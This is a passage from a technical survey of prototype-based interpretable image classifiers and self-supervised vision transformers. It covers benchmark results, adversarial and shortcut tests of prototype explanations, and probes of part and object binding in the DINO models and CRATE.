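| Unconstrained ResNet-34 | 75.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 63.4% |
| TesNet | Out of memory |
| ProtoPool | Out of memory |

On ImageNet, ProtoPNet lost 9.6 points of accuracy and Deformable ProtoPNet lost 11.7, even though both started from a network that already classified the dataset well. ProtoPNet's accuracy is less than two points above the best ImageNet result for capsules. TesNet, the most accurate of the four on birds, could not process even one image at a time on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

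Memory use grows with the number of classes because each class needs its own prototypes. With ten prototypes per class, the prototype layer has 2,000 for the birds and 10,000 for ImageNet. Comparing them with 49 regions gives 98,000 similarities per image for the birds and 490,000 for ImageNet. The final layer grows faster, because it connects every prototype to every class. For *K* classes it has 10*K*² weights, which is 400,000 for the birds and 10 million for ImageNet. An ordinary linear head on ResNet-34 has 512 weights per class, or about half a million for ImageNet.

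These numbers alone would not fill the card's memory. Ten million weights take up about 40 megabytes, and ProtoPNet did run. Tan and colleagues blame the more complicated ways in which TesNet and ProtoPool handle prototypes. TesNet's training, for example, also pushes the prototypes of different classes apart, which involves comparing pairs of classes. Going from 200 classes to 1,000 increases the number of pairs about 25 times, from 19,900 to 499,500. ProtoPool needs fewer prototypes because classes share them, but it has to learn which ones each class uses, and that record grows with the numbers of prototypes and classes. Both models might run with more efficient code or a larger card, so we can't tell from the memory failures how accurate they would be.

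The accuracy results also need some caution, because Tan and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method, which splits a trained network's final layer into part vectors without changing its predictions. They do not describe searching for settings suited to ImageNet, and ProtoPNet is sensitive to such choices. With one backbone, switching to cosine similarity raised its accuracy on birds by 9.4 points, almost as much as it lost on ImageNet. A well-tuned version might do considerably better, but Deformable ProtoPNet already uses cosine similarity and lost more accuracy on ImageNet than the original.

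## Whether prototype explanations mean what they show

Losing about ten points of accuracy on ImageNet could be acceptable in some applications if ProtoPNet's explanations were reliable. When ProtoPNet pairs a bird's head with a stored photograph of a sparrow's head, a person will assume that the two regions matched because they look alike and that the match came from the highlighted pixels. The architecture doesn't guarantee either, because it compares feature vectors from an opaque backbone.

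### Similarity to the network and to a person

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argue that people can interpret ProtoPNet only if image regions with a high similarity score look alike to a person, and regions that look alike to a person get a high score. They tested each condition on CUB-200-2011.

The "head on stomach" experiment tested whether a prototype could score high similarity with a region that looks nothing like it. It started with a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. A search procedure then adjusted the pixels in 40 small steps to raise the prototype's similarity somewhere else, such as the stomach, and lower it at the head. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice.

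In one of Hoffmann and colleagues' attacks on ProtoPNet, the head prototype matched the stomach more strongly than it had matched the head before the attack, and the model still identified the species correctly. To measure how often such attacks work, they attacked the five strongest prototypes in each of 200 photographs and counted a success if the match for at least one prototype moved. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with ResNet-34.

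Almost any neural network is vulnerable to noise designed to fool it. A similar attack on the predictions reduced the accuracy of both ProtoPNets to zero. The experiment therefore shows that prototypes share this weakness, but it is weak evidence that the explanations are wrong for ordinary photographs.

The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds this kind of noise to the training images. It reduced the attack's success rate to 34.0% for ResNet-18 and 27.0% for ResNet-34. However, it also lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34, about twice ProtoPNet's drop on ImageNet.

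In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species and trained new ProtoPNets on the mixture. They used JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail and leaves faint artefacts that people barely notice. Something similar could happen by accident, without an attacker, if photographs of different classes came from different sources. The table compares these networks with ones trained on ordinary photographs and ones trained on photographs that had a 50% chance of compression whatever the species.

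| Backbone | Ordinary training, ordinary test | Half the species compressed, same in test | Half the species compressed, ordinary test | Random compression, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

The networks had learned to use the compression artefacts as a clue to the species, and accuracy fell by more than 30 points without them. This reliance was not visible in the explanations. For a compressed photograph, ProtoPNet highlighted a plausible part of the bird and paired it with a matching prototype. When Hoffmann and colleagues supplied the uncompressed version, which looks almost identical, the similarity dropped sharply and other prototypes often became the strongest matches.

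An unconstrained network would probably have learned the same shortcut, but exposing shortcuts is one of the main reasons to use an interpretable model. Compressing training photographs at random solved most of the problem and made the similarity scores much less erratic, with accuracy within two points of ordinary training. But an engineer would apply this fix only after suspecting compression, and the explanations would not have raised that suspicion.

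### Whether a prototype stays on one part

A prototype that represents a beak should match beaks in every photograph. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, measured this with the labelled parts in CUB-200-2011. For each test photograph of a prototype's species, they centred a 72-by-72-pixel box on the prototype's best match and recorded which of the 15 labelled parts fell inside.

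Let *a*ⱼᵢ be the share of these photographs in which the box of prototype *j* contains part *i*. A prototype is consistent if its box contains some particular part at least 80% of the time, and the consistency score is the share of a network's *M* prototypes that meet this standard:

consistency = (number of prototypes with maxᵢ *a*ⱼᵢ ≥ 0.8) / *M*

The stability score measures how often the box still contains exactly the same parts after random noise is added to the photograph, averaged over all prototypes.

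Suppose a network has two prototypes and is tested on 30 photographs. The first prototype's box contains the beak in 27 photographs, or 90%, so that prototype is consistent. The second prototype's box contains the wing in 15 and the belly in 12, so its highest share is 50% and it is not consistent. One of the two prototypes is consistent, so the network's consistency score is 50%. If noise leaves the parts in the first box unchanged in 24 photographs and those in the second unchanged in 12, the stability score is the average of 80% and 40%, or 60%.

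The next table gives the scores with a ResNet-34 backbone. The last row shows a modified ProtoPNet that Huang and colleagues designed to score better.

| Model | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
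| Modified ProtoPNet | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15.1% to 31.6% across five backbones, so at least two-thirds of its prototypes did not match the same part from image to image. Even a consistent prototype may not represent a single part, because the box marking its location covers about a tenth of the image and can contain several labelled parts of the head.

More accurate prototype networks tended to score higher on both measures. Huang and colleagues also found that ProtoPNet was more accurate on species with a larger share of consistent prototypes, and that its prototypes became more consistent during training. They argue that interpretability and accuracy need not conflict, because a network makes mistakes when it compares a head in one photograph with a stomach in another.

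The paper's own figures suggest that prototype consistency is only loosely linked to accuracy. ProtoPNet was most consistent on VGG-19 and ResNet-152, the two backbones on which it was least accurate. Combining five ProtoTrees raised accuracy from 82.2% to 87.2%, but consistency only from 16.4% to 16.8%.

The modified ProtoPNet has two main additions. Deep layers of a network can lose information about where features came from, so one addition trains the deep feature map to preserve a shallow layer's pattern of similarities between locations. The other calculates each species' score from that species' prototypes alone. In the original ProtoPNet, a match to a chipping sparrow's wing prototype lowers the field sparrow's score, so training discourages the prototype from matching the field sparrow's nearly identical wing.

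With ResNet-34, simpler changes to the similarity function, training loss and settings had already raised consistency to 52.9%. Scoring each species separately raised it to 67.5%, and aligning the deep and shallow layers raised it to 70.6%. None of these steps reduced accuracy. The final network is 0.6 to 1.7 points more accurate than Tan and colleagues' unconstrained networks on four of the five backbones, but the two teams cropped their photographs differently, which could explain the lead.

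### Whether the highlighted pixels produced the match

Consistency scores depend on where the box is, but the box may not contain all the pixels that produced the match. Each vector in ProtoPNet's 7-by-7 grid corresponds to one region of the photograph, but after many convolutional layers its values can depend on a much larger area.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether a prototype's match depends only on the pixels highlighted in its explanation. For each test photograph, they found the prototype with the strongest match and drew a box around the top 10% of its similarity map. They then left the box untouched and searched for changes elsewhere in the image that would reduce the prototype's similarity. If the match depended only on the highlighted pixels, these changes would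 have no effect.

After the changes outside the box, ProtoPNet's strongest prototype lost 23.7% of its similarity on average, and about 13 more prototypes from other species overtook it. Accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. The table shows accuracy before and after the changes for four models, with and without a fix that Sacha and colleagues propose.

| Model | Similarity lost | Accuracy | Similarity lost, with fix | Accuracy, with fix |
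|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% → 68.2% | 1.7% | 76.5% → 74.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6% → 75.8% | 0.1% | 82.6% → 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8% → 76.0% | 8.4% | 81.2% → 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5% → 70.4% | 1.7% | 82.9% → 78.0% |

ProtoTree's 82.5% is 12 points above the figure Tan and colleagues give for the same type of backbone, so its training or pretraining may have differed.

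These results show that the region outside the box can affect the match, but not how much it normally does, because the changes were designed to do as much damage as possible. The fall in accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how misleading the boxes are. TesNet's accuracy fell by 5.8 points even though its strongest prototype lost only 3.4% of its similarity, so the changes must have affected more than that one match.

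The fix covers random rectangles of the training photographs with grey or noise, which encourages prototypes to rely on local detail. It also passes each photograph through the network a second time with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. The second pass makes training take about 40% longer.

For ProtoPNet, covering random rectangles alone reduced the lost similarity from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76.4% to 78.6%. Adding the penalty reduced the lost similarity further, to 1.7%, but removed most of the accuracy gain. A strong penalty can lower accuracy more, as it did for ProtoTree, which fell to 72.4%. The fix hardly helped ProtoPool.

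TesNet was fairly robust even without the fix. It remained so when Sacha and colleagues removed its special training losses, so they attribute the robustness to its similarity function, which projects feature vectors onto the prototypes instead of measuring distances. In Moffett and colleagues' experiments, a similar change to ProtoPNet's similarity function greatly improved its accuracy on birds, so this choice may help both accuracy and explanations.

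### Removing parts from artificial birds

A more direct test of an explanation is to remove a part and see whether the prediction changes as much as the explanation implies. This is hard to do with photographs, because blacking out a beak produces an image unlike any in the training set. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) solves this with computer-generated birds. Each of the 50 species has a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and any of these parts can be left out. The training set includes birds with missing parts, so removing a part doesn't produce an unfamiliar kind of image.

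To measure a part's true importance, Hesse and colleagues remove it and record how far the score of the correct species falls. They compare the resulting ranking of the five parts with the explanation's ranking using Spearman's correlation *ρ*, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The correctness score is (1 + *ρ*) / 2, averaged over the test images. If an explanation swaps the two most important parts and ranks the other three correctly, *ρ* is 0.9 and the score is 0.95. Rankings unrelated to the true ones would average 0.5.

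ProtoPNet's published score was 0.24, which would mean its explanations tended to rank the parts in reverse. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, traced this score to an error in the FunnyBirds code. The corrected score was 0.75.

The way ProtoPNet displays its explanations also lowered the score. Hesse and colleagues used boxes, and a box around a scattered similarity map can cover nearly the whole bird. When Opłatek and colleagues used the similarity maps instead, the correctness score rose to 0.83.

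The boxes scored higher than the maps (0.91 versus 0.84) on a test that keeps only the parts an explanation marks as important and checks whether the prediction stays the same. But a box that covers most of the bird passes this test easily, because almost nothing is removed. The maps are therefore the better explanation, although people may find several overlapping maps harder to read than a box.

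A score of 0.83 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.66, so ProtoPNet's maps rank the parts fairly well but make mistakes. The result may not apply to other backbones. In an earlier version of the experiment, which used Opłatek and colleagues' own code, ProtoPNet scored 0.73 with ResNet-50 but only 0.48 with VGG-19 and 0.49 with DenseNet-169, which is no better than chance. That code gave quite different results from the corrected FunnyBirds code on some other measures, so the exact figures are uncertain. Real birds could also be harder, because their parts vary more and blend into one another.

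### A broader comparison

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, applied 22 measures to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four datasets. They conclude that PIP-Net is the most interpretable of the three. It was also the most accurate on all four datasets, with 74.0% on CUB-200-2011, compared with 70.2% for ProtoPNet and 67.3% for ProtoPool. These accuracies are well below the original ones, and they attribute the drop mainly to changes they made so that the models would be comparable.

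PIP-Net's prototypes moved the least when Schlinge and colleagues slightly changed the brightness, colour and sharpness of the photographs, probably because its self-supervised training rewards it for assigning two altered copies of an image region to the same prototype. PIP-Net also used fewer prototypes at a time. On a typical bird photograph, about 68 of its prototypes had similarity scores at least a tenth as high as the strongest one's, compared with about 1,350 of ProtoPNet's 2,000.

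Most of ProtoPNet's prototypes have almost no effect on any given species, so the total count makes its explanations look more complicated than they are. About 99.3% of the weights in its final layer were close to zero, which leaves an average of 14 prototypes per species. A person could inspect 14 matches, but an explanation that shows only the top two or three would leave out most of them.

Schlinge and colleagues report that consistency was low for all three models and only slightly better for PIP-Net. They suggest that a typical prototype captures several parts. But their measure averages over the labelled parts, while Huang and colleagues' takes the most frequent one. If the average includes all 15 parts, as the formula implies, a prototype that always landed only on the beak would score just 7%. A low score is therefore weak evidence that prototypes capture several parts. The example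 images support the same conclusion, though, because the region a prototype highlights in a test photograph often differs from the one it highlights in the most similar training photograph.

Schlinge and colleagues also tested Chen and colleagues' procedure for removing background prototypes. It removed only about 5% of ProtoPNet's bird prototypes and hardly changed how much background the remaining prototypes covered. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points, which Schlinge and colleagues take as a sign that background prototypes matter to the classification. But the fall is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it could be due to chance. Despite PIP-Net's other advantages, its prototypes overlapped the background even more than ProtoPNet's.

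### Whether people can spot mistakes

People can use an explanation to decide whether to accept a prediction. In *HIVE* (2021), Kim, Meister and colleagues studied this with nearly 1,000 participants and four kinds of explanation, including those of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The explanations increased trust even when the prediction was wrong, and they were not distinct enough for people to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

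This seriously weakens the case that prototypes make a model safer to use. ProtoPNet also shows matching parts for its wrong predictions, because those predictions result from high similarity scores too. For example, a clay-coloured sparrow misidentified as a Brewer's sparrow would appear beside photographs of a Brewer's sparrow, which has a very similar head. A person who can't tell the two species apart would have little reason to doubt the prediction.

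The study may have made the task harder than it would be in practice. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) points out that participants saw prototypes separated by class and without their similarity scores, although ProtoPNet adds up those scores to reach its decision. The scores could have warned participants of a possible mistake when the predicted species was only narrowly ahead of the second. The paper also argues that people give unreliable answers when asked to rate vague qualities on a fine scale. That objection applies less to the simpler question of whether a prediction is right.

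Better prototypes would not necessarily help people catch a model's errors. Huang et al. and Sacha et al. evaluated their fixes with part labels and altered images, but did not test whether people caught more errors. A prototype could match the beak in every photograph and depend only on the beak, yet not reveal that the model had confused two species with nearly identical beaks.

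## Parts and objects that emerge in self-supervised vision transformers

Some vision transformers learn to group the patches of an object and to tell its parts apart without being designed to. The best-known are Meta's self-supervised DINO models. If part structure comes with ordinary training, a model might not need to give up accuracy for it. DINO features contain a lot of information about parts, but researchers have not found a parse tree in them, and the information is not always easy to extract.

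### How DINO learns without labels

Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, introduced DINO as a form of distillation. Distillation normally trains a student network to reproduce the outputs of a finished teacher. DINO starts without a teacher and builds one from the student during training:

1. DINO takes several crops from one photograph and randomly changes their colours and sharpness. Two global crops typically cover more than half of the photograph each, and several local crops cover less than half.
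2. The teacher processes only the global crops, and the student processes all of them.
3. Each network turns its raw outputs *g*ᵢ into probabilities *P*ᵢ = exp(*g*ᵢ/*τ*) / Σₖ exp(*g*ₖ/*τ*), where a lower temperature *τ* makes the largest probability stand out more. Nobody assigns a meaning to any output.
4. Training adjusts the student so that its probabilities for one crop match the teacher's for a different crop.
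5. The teacher's weights *θ*ₜ move slightly towards the student's weights *θ*ₛ, by the rule *θ*ₜ ← *λθ*ₜ + (1 − *λ*)*θ*ₛ. The value of *λ* rises from 0.996 to 1 during training.

A student network given a view of only a dog's ear has to match the teacher network's output for a view of most of the dog. This rewards features that connect a part to its object.

As in GLOM, training could end in collapse, with both networks giving the same output for every image. DINO prevents this with two operations on the teacher. Centring subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs, so that no single output dominates. Sharpening gives the teacher a lower temperature than the student, so that the teacher's probabilities don't become equal.

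Suppose the teacher and student networks each have three outputs, and both produce (0.1, 0, −0.1) after centring. With a temperature of 0.05, the teacher's probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. With a temperature of 0.1, the student's are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The cross-entropy loss is 0.56, but it would be 0.44 if the probabilities matched. Training therefore still pushes the student's probability for the first output higher.

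The slow-moving teacher is essential. When Caron and colleagues used an exact copy of the student as the teacher, accuracy on ImageNet was 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. With a moving average of the student as the teacher, it was 72.8%. Both figures come from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each image from the most similar training images.

DINO's best linear probe reached 80.1% accuracy on ImageNet, using a base-size transformer with 8-by-8-pixel patches. A small transformer scored 77.0% with DINO and a linear probe, compared with 79.8% with ordinary supervised training. With fine-tuning, DINO scored 81.5%, higher than the supervised network's 79.9%.

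### Attention maps that outline objects

The class token's attention weights show how much information it takes from each patch. Caron and colleagues found that these weights in DINO's last layer tended to trace the outlines of objects. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights, and different heads often highlighted different objects or parts.

Caron and colleagues kept the patches that together received 60% of a head's attention and compared them with hand-drawn outlines from PASCAL VOC 2012. They used the Jaccard similarity, which is the area two masks share divided by the area they cover together. If a mask covers 40 patches, the object covers 50 and they share 30, then together they cover 60, so the similarity is 30/60, or 50%.

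DINO scored 45.9% with a small transformer and 16-pixel patches. The same architecture scored 27.3% after supervised training, not far above a random baseline of 22.0%, so DINO's higher score must come from its training. Still, a score of 45.9% corresponds to a rough outline, and the evidence that attention heads pick out parts consists of example pictures.

### DINOv2 and DINOv3

DINOv2 added a second task, in which the student learns to predict the teacher's features for image patches it cannot see. DINOv3 keeps both tasks and increases the largest model from 1.1 billion to 6.7 billion weights. Its main training set has 1.689 billion images, which Meta selected from about 17 billion public Instagram images.

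Siméoni and colleagues tested the frozen models' patch features on several tasks. In one, a linear layer labels every pixel of everyday scenes from the ADE20K dataset. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), the Jaccard similarity averaged over classes. Another task, SPair, is more relevant to parts because it tests whether the features can match a point on one object, such as the tip of a cat's ear, with the same point on a different object of the same class.

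The table compares these results with ImageNet accuracy. DINOv2's ImageNet figure comes from Schaffer and colleagues, and the rest come from Siméoni and colleagues.

| Backbone | Pretraining data | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K mIoU | SPair points matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | Images with text | 89.3% | 38.9% | 23.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with text | 89.1% | 42.7% | 42.6% |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 87.0% | 49.5% | 56.1% |
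| DINOv3 | Images only | 88.4% | 55.9% | 58.7% |

PEcore is the most accurate classifier of the four but has the worst patch features, so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to how well a backbone represents parts. DINOv3 comes within one percentage point of PEcore on ImageNet and matches more than twice as many keypoints on SPair, so good part features don't require a large loss of accuracy.

However, part features don't always improve with more training. When Siméoni and colleagues trained the largest model for a million steps, its ImageNet accuracy kept rising, but its segmentation score peaked at around 200,000 steps and then fell below its early level. Patch features had begun to resemble the class token and the features of unrelated patches in the image, which suggests they were losing information about their own location.

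DINOv3's remedy is Gram anchoring. It makes the similarities between patches stay close to those in an earlier version of the network, whose patch features were better. If **X**ₛ contains the student's patch vectors, scaled to length 1, and **X**_G contains the earlier network's, the added loss is

‖**X**ₛ**X**ₛᵀ − **X**_G**X**_Gᵀ‖²

Each entry of **X**ₛ**X**ₛᵀ is the cosine similarity between two patches. The patch vectors can change as long as these similarities don't. For example, if two patches on a bird's wing have a similarity of 0.9 in the earlier network, the student can represent the wing differently but has to keep the similarity between those patches near 0.9.

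Siméoni and colleagues had to add a term to the training loss, called Gram anchoring, to preserve the local structure. With it, the ADE20K score rose from 50.3% to 55.7% in one set of experiments, while ImageNet accuracy fell only slightly, from 88.2% to 88.0%.

Object discovery also got worse between generations. In this task, the TokenCut algorithm separates an object from the background using only similarities between patches. The original DINO did well, but Siméoni and colleagues write that DINOv2 "fails at object discovery", partly because of artefacts in its patch features. DINOv3 did better than both.

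Meta also trained smaller networks to imitate the largest DINOv3 model. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images, includes four of them as strong general-purpose baselines.

### Evidence for parts

Good segmentation of whole objects doesn't prove that a network represents their parts. *Understanding Self-Supervised Pretraining with Part-Aware Representation Learning* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2023) tested part representation directly in seven frozen base-size transformers, six of them self-supervised and one, DeiT, trained on ImageNet labels.

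Among the self-supervised models, DINO and MoCo v3 learn by comparing different crops of the same image. BEiT, MAE and CAE learn by predicting the content of hidden patches, and iBOT uses both methods.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that comparing random crops encourages a network to learn about parts because a crop often contains only part of an object, and the network must infer the whole from it. Hiding patches, they suggest, also encourages this because the network must infer one part from another.

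Their retrieval test used small squares cropped around labelled points on birds from CUB-200-2011 and on objects from MS-COCO. Given one square, such as a beak, the model ranked all the others by similarity, ideally with the other beaks first. The model received no further training, and the score was average precision. In a second test, a linear classifier named the part in each square. A third used a linear layer to label the pixels of 209 kinds of part in ADE20K photographs.

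| Model | ImageNet linear probe | Bird part retrieval | MS-COCO part retrieval | Bird part classification | Part segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT (supervised) | 81.8% | 35.0% | 44.1% | 90.9% | 27.3% |
| MoCo v3 | 76.2% | 50.8% | 52.3% | 93.8% | 27.1% |
| DINO | 77.3% | 48.9% | 51.8% | 93.2% | 28.9% |
| BEiT | 41.8% | 27.9% | 35.3% | 55.4% | 18.6% |
| MAE | 67.8% | 28.5% | 37.1% | 86.9% | 26.3% |
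| CAE | 70.4% | 58.0% | 57.0% | 89.5% | 28.4% |
| iBOT | 79.5% | 49.3% | 59.2% | 93.8% | 32.2% |

DeiT had the highest ImageNet accuracy, but four of the six self-supervised models beat it at retrieving parts, by 8 to 23 points. The other two, BEiT and MAE, did worse than DeiT on all four part measures in the table. Whether self-supervision produces good part features therefore depends on the training task.

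The advantage is smaller for segmentation. MoCo v3 scored slightly lower than DeiT on ADE20K parts, and DINO scored slightly lower than DeiT on a dataset of human body parts. Only CAE and iBOT beat DeiT on all three segmentation datasets that Zhu and colleagues used.

MAE's features also perform better with a more flexible classifier. When Zhu and colleagues added an attention layer before the linear layer, MAE classified MS-COCO parts with 93.9% accuracy, compared with 91.4% for DeiT. MAE's features may contain information about parts in a form that a linear classifier can't easily use.

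Retrieval results also support the idea that networks trained on crops infer wholes from parts. These networks are trained with a small extra module, the projection head, which researchers discard after training. MoCo v3 scored 50.8% at retrieving bird parts with the features before this module and 28.4% with the features after it, but at retrieving whole objects from CIFAR-10, it scored 40.6% before and 56.0% after. The module seems to turn a description of a part into a description of the object.

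There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. Zhu and colleagues enlarged each square to the size of a full image, so retrieval and classification tested parts in isolation, not within an object. They also used published models with different training lengths and recipes, so the training task isn't the only difference between the models.

In 2022, Adrian Ziegler and Yuki Asano used patch features to discover parts without part labels. They fine-tuned a pretrained transformer with a loss that clusters its patch tokens. The clusters can serve as candidate parts, and parts that often occur together can be joined into objects. The clusters have no names, so a person has to work out what each one represents.

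### Whether a network binds patches into objects

Psychologists use "binding" to mean grouping features into individual objects, such as matching a wheel to its car rather than only recognising it as a wheel. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested whether patch tokens contain enough information to tell if two patches belong to the same object.

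They trained small classifiers, or probes, on pairs of patch tokens from ADE20K photographs while the transformer stayed frozen. The most accurate probe computes the probability that tokens **x** and **y** belong to the same object as

*p* = *σ*(**x**ᵀ**W**₁ᵀ**W**₂**y** + *b*)

where *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The matrices **W**₁ and **W**₂ reduce each token to a shorter vector, and the probe compares the two short vectors with a dot product. Attention compares tokens in a similar way, so a transformer could in principle use the same information.

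A linear probe can't tell whether two patches belong to the same object, because it adds a separate score for each token. Suppose one number in each token is 1 for patches on the left-hand car and −1 for patches on the right-hand car. The numbers for two patches on the same car add up to 2 or −2, and those for patches on different cars add up to 0, so no single cut-off separates "same" from "different". Multiplying the two numbers does separate them, giving 1 for the same car and −1 for different cars.

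Most pairs of patches in a photograph belong to different objects, so always answering "different" is correct 72.6% of the time. The table shows how much better than this baseline the probe did on the best layer of each network.

| Network | Probe accuracy | Points above 72.6% |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 14.1 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 14.9 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 17.6 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 16.2 |
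| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2% | 11.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 10.3 |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3% | 3.7 |

The probe worked best on DINOv2, although supervised and CLIP networks also contained the information. MAE did poorly here too, despite having the same basic architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that networks acquire binding from particular training tasks.

In an artificial scene with two identical red cars, a similar car and a red boat, the probe increasingly distinguished one car from another in the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, but began to group all the cars together in later layers. The final features, which most applications use, may therefore be worse at separating individual objects than earlier ones.

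A probe can find information that the network never uses. To check for this, Li and colleagues took the component of each token that the probe relies on and shuffled it among the patches of an image. Segmentation of individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2% mIoU, and DINO's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. This suggests the network uses the component. But the component may also contain other information about the patches, so shuffling it could worsen both results for reasons unrelated to binding. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

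### How far the binding extends

Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe could score well mainly by grouping neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a preprint by an independent researcher, measured how the result depends on distance. For two patches of the same object at a distance of *d* patches, the probability that the probe links them roughly follows

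*P*(same | *d*) = *a*e^(−*d*/*λ*) + *c*

The first term fades with distance, and *c* is the level that remains. For DINOv3 on MS-COCO photographs, *λ* was about 5.5 patches and *c* about 0.43, so the first term loses 63% of its value every 5.5 patches. The measured probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart, so the probe usually failed to link distant patches of one object.

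This matters most for large objects. On ADE20K, the probe correctly linked 97.5% of pairs within objects covering two to four patches, but only 61.6% within objects covering at least 64. The distance effect appeared with three kinds of probe and in CLIP, although its size varied considerably between probes.

Singal also found that the probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class, such as two chairs, than two objects of different classes, such as a chair and a table. With simple cosine similarity between tokens, the gap was only about 5 to 6 points. The binding signal thus seems to combine closeness in the image with shared class, rather than track which particular object a token belongs to.

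The probe linked a part to its whole, such as a handle to a mug, as often as it linked two patches within the whole. A parse tree requires a further distinction, because the handle's patches should group together at one level and join the rest of the mug at the next. This signal has only one level, whereas GLOM's islands were meant to provide several.

However, the probe was trained on outlines of whole objects, which probably include the parts, so its training favored ignoring the boundary between a handle and a mug. The experiments by Zhu and colleagues show that similar networks do contain information that distinguishes parts. A test is still needed to show whether one network represents the parts, the wholes and the links between them consistently.

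### CRATE: a transformer derived from an objective

A model can also learn object outlines without self-supervision or labelled outlines. In 2023, Yaodong Yu, Yi Ma and colleagues introduced CRATE, a transformer whose layers they derived from a mathematical goal called sparse rate reduction. The goal favours tokens that lie close to a few simple subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents), are spread out as a whole, and have few nonzero entries.

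Each CRATE layer takes two approximate steps towards this goal. An attention step moves the tokens closer to the subspaces, and a second step makes the tokens sparse. The attention step uses one learned matrix in place of a standard transformer's separate query, key and value matrices. The derivation shows what each layer is meant to do, but it doesn't specify that any subspace should represent a wing or a wheel.

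When trained on ordinary supervised image classification, CRATE produced attention maps that separated objects from the background better than those of a standard supervised vision transformer, though not as well as DINO's. The architecture can therefore provide some of the structure that DINO gets from its training task.

CRATE was initially less accurate than standard transformers and improved little with size, levelling off at about 71% on ImageNet. A modified version from 2024, CRATE-α, reached 83.2% at base size and 85.1% at large size. It was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of labelled images, so not all of this increase is due to the new design. The team reported that CRATE-α's object segmentation also improved with size. CRATE-α has scaled better than any capsule or GLOM-style network, but 85.1% is still 3.3 points below DINOv3's linear probe.

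### Larger models are not always easier to read

Larger DINOv2 models were more accurate but not consistently easier to interpret. Schaffer and colleagues showed this with their patch-decoding test, which uses a network's classification head to score every patch for the correct class.

If an elephant's patches score 6 and 4 and the background patches score 3 and 1, the averages are 5 and 2. The object's average is higher, so the image counts as aligned. The final result, *A*, is the share of aligned images.

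Schaffer and colleagues call a network aligned if *A* is at least 66.7%, inverted if it is below 33.3%, and unexplainable if it is in between. In an unexplainable network, a higher score for one region than another is only weak evidence of where the object is.

Each DINOv2 model was tested with and without register tokens, extra tokens in which the network can store information about the whole image.

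| DINOv2 model | ImageNet accuracy | *A* | ImageNet accuracy, with registers | *A*, with registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.1% | 96.7% | 80.8% | 97.7% |
| Base | 84.3% | 94.4% | 84.4% | 97.9% |
| Large | 86.1% | 63.5% | 86.5% | 41.1% |
| Giant | 86.6% | 75.6% | 87.0% | 96.8% |

Accuracy rose with each increase in model size, but both large models were unexplainable. Both giant models were aligned, so explainability doesn't simply decline with size. Checking the small and base models would not have revealed that the method would fail on the large ones.

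The problem doesn't appear to come from the way the test handles DINOv2. DINOv2's usual head uses the class token and the average of the patch tokens, so Schaffer and colleagues also trained heads that use only the class token. The large models then scored 65.0% and 39.2%, which is still unexplainable. The result did depend on the photograph's subject. In the last layer of the large model without registers, the maps were not aligned for animals but were aligned for other objects.

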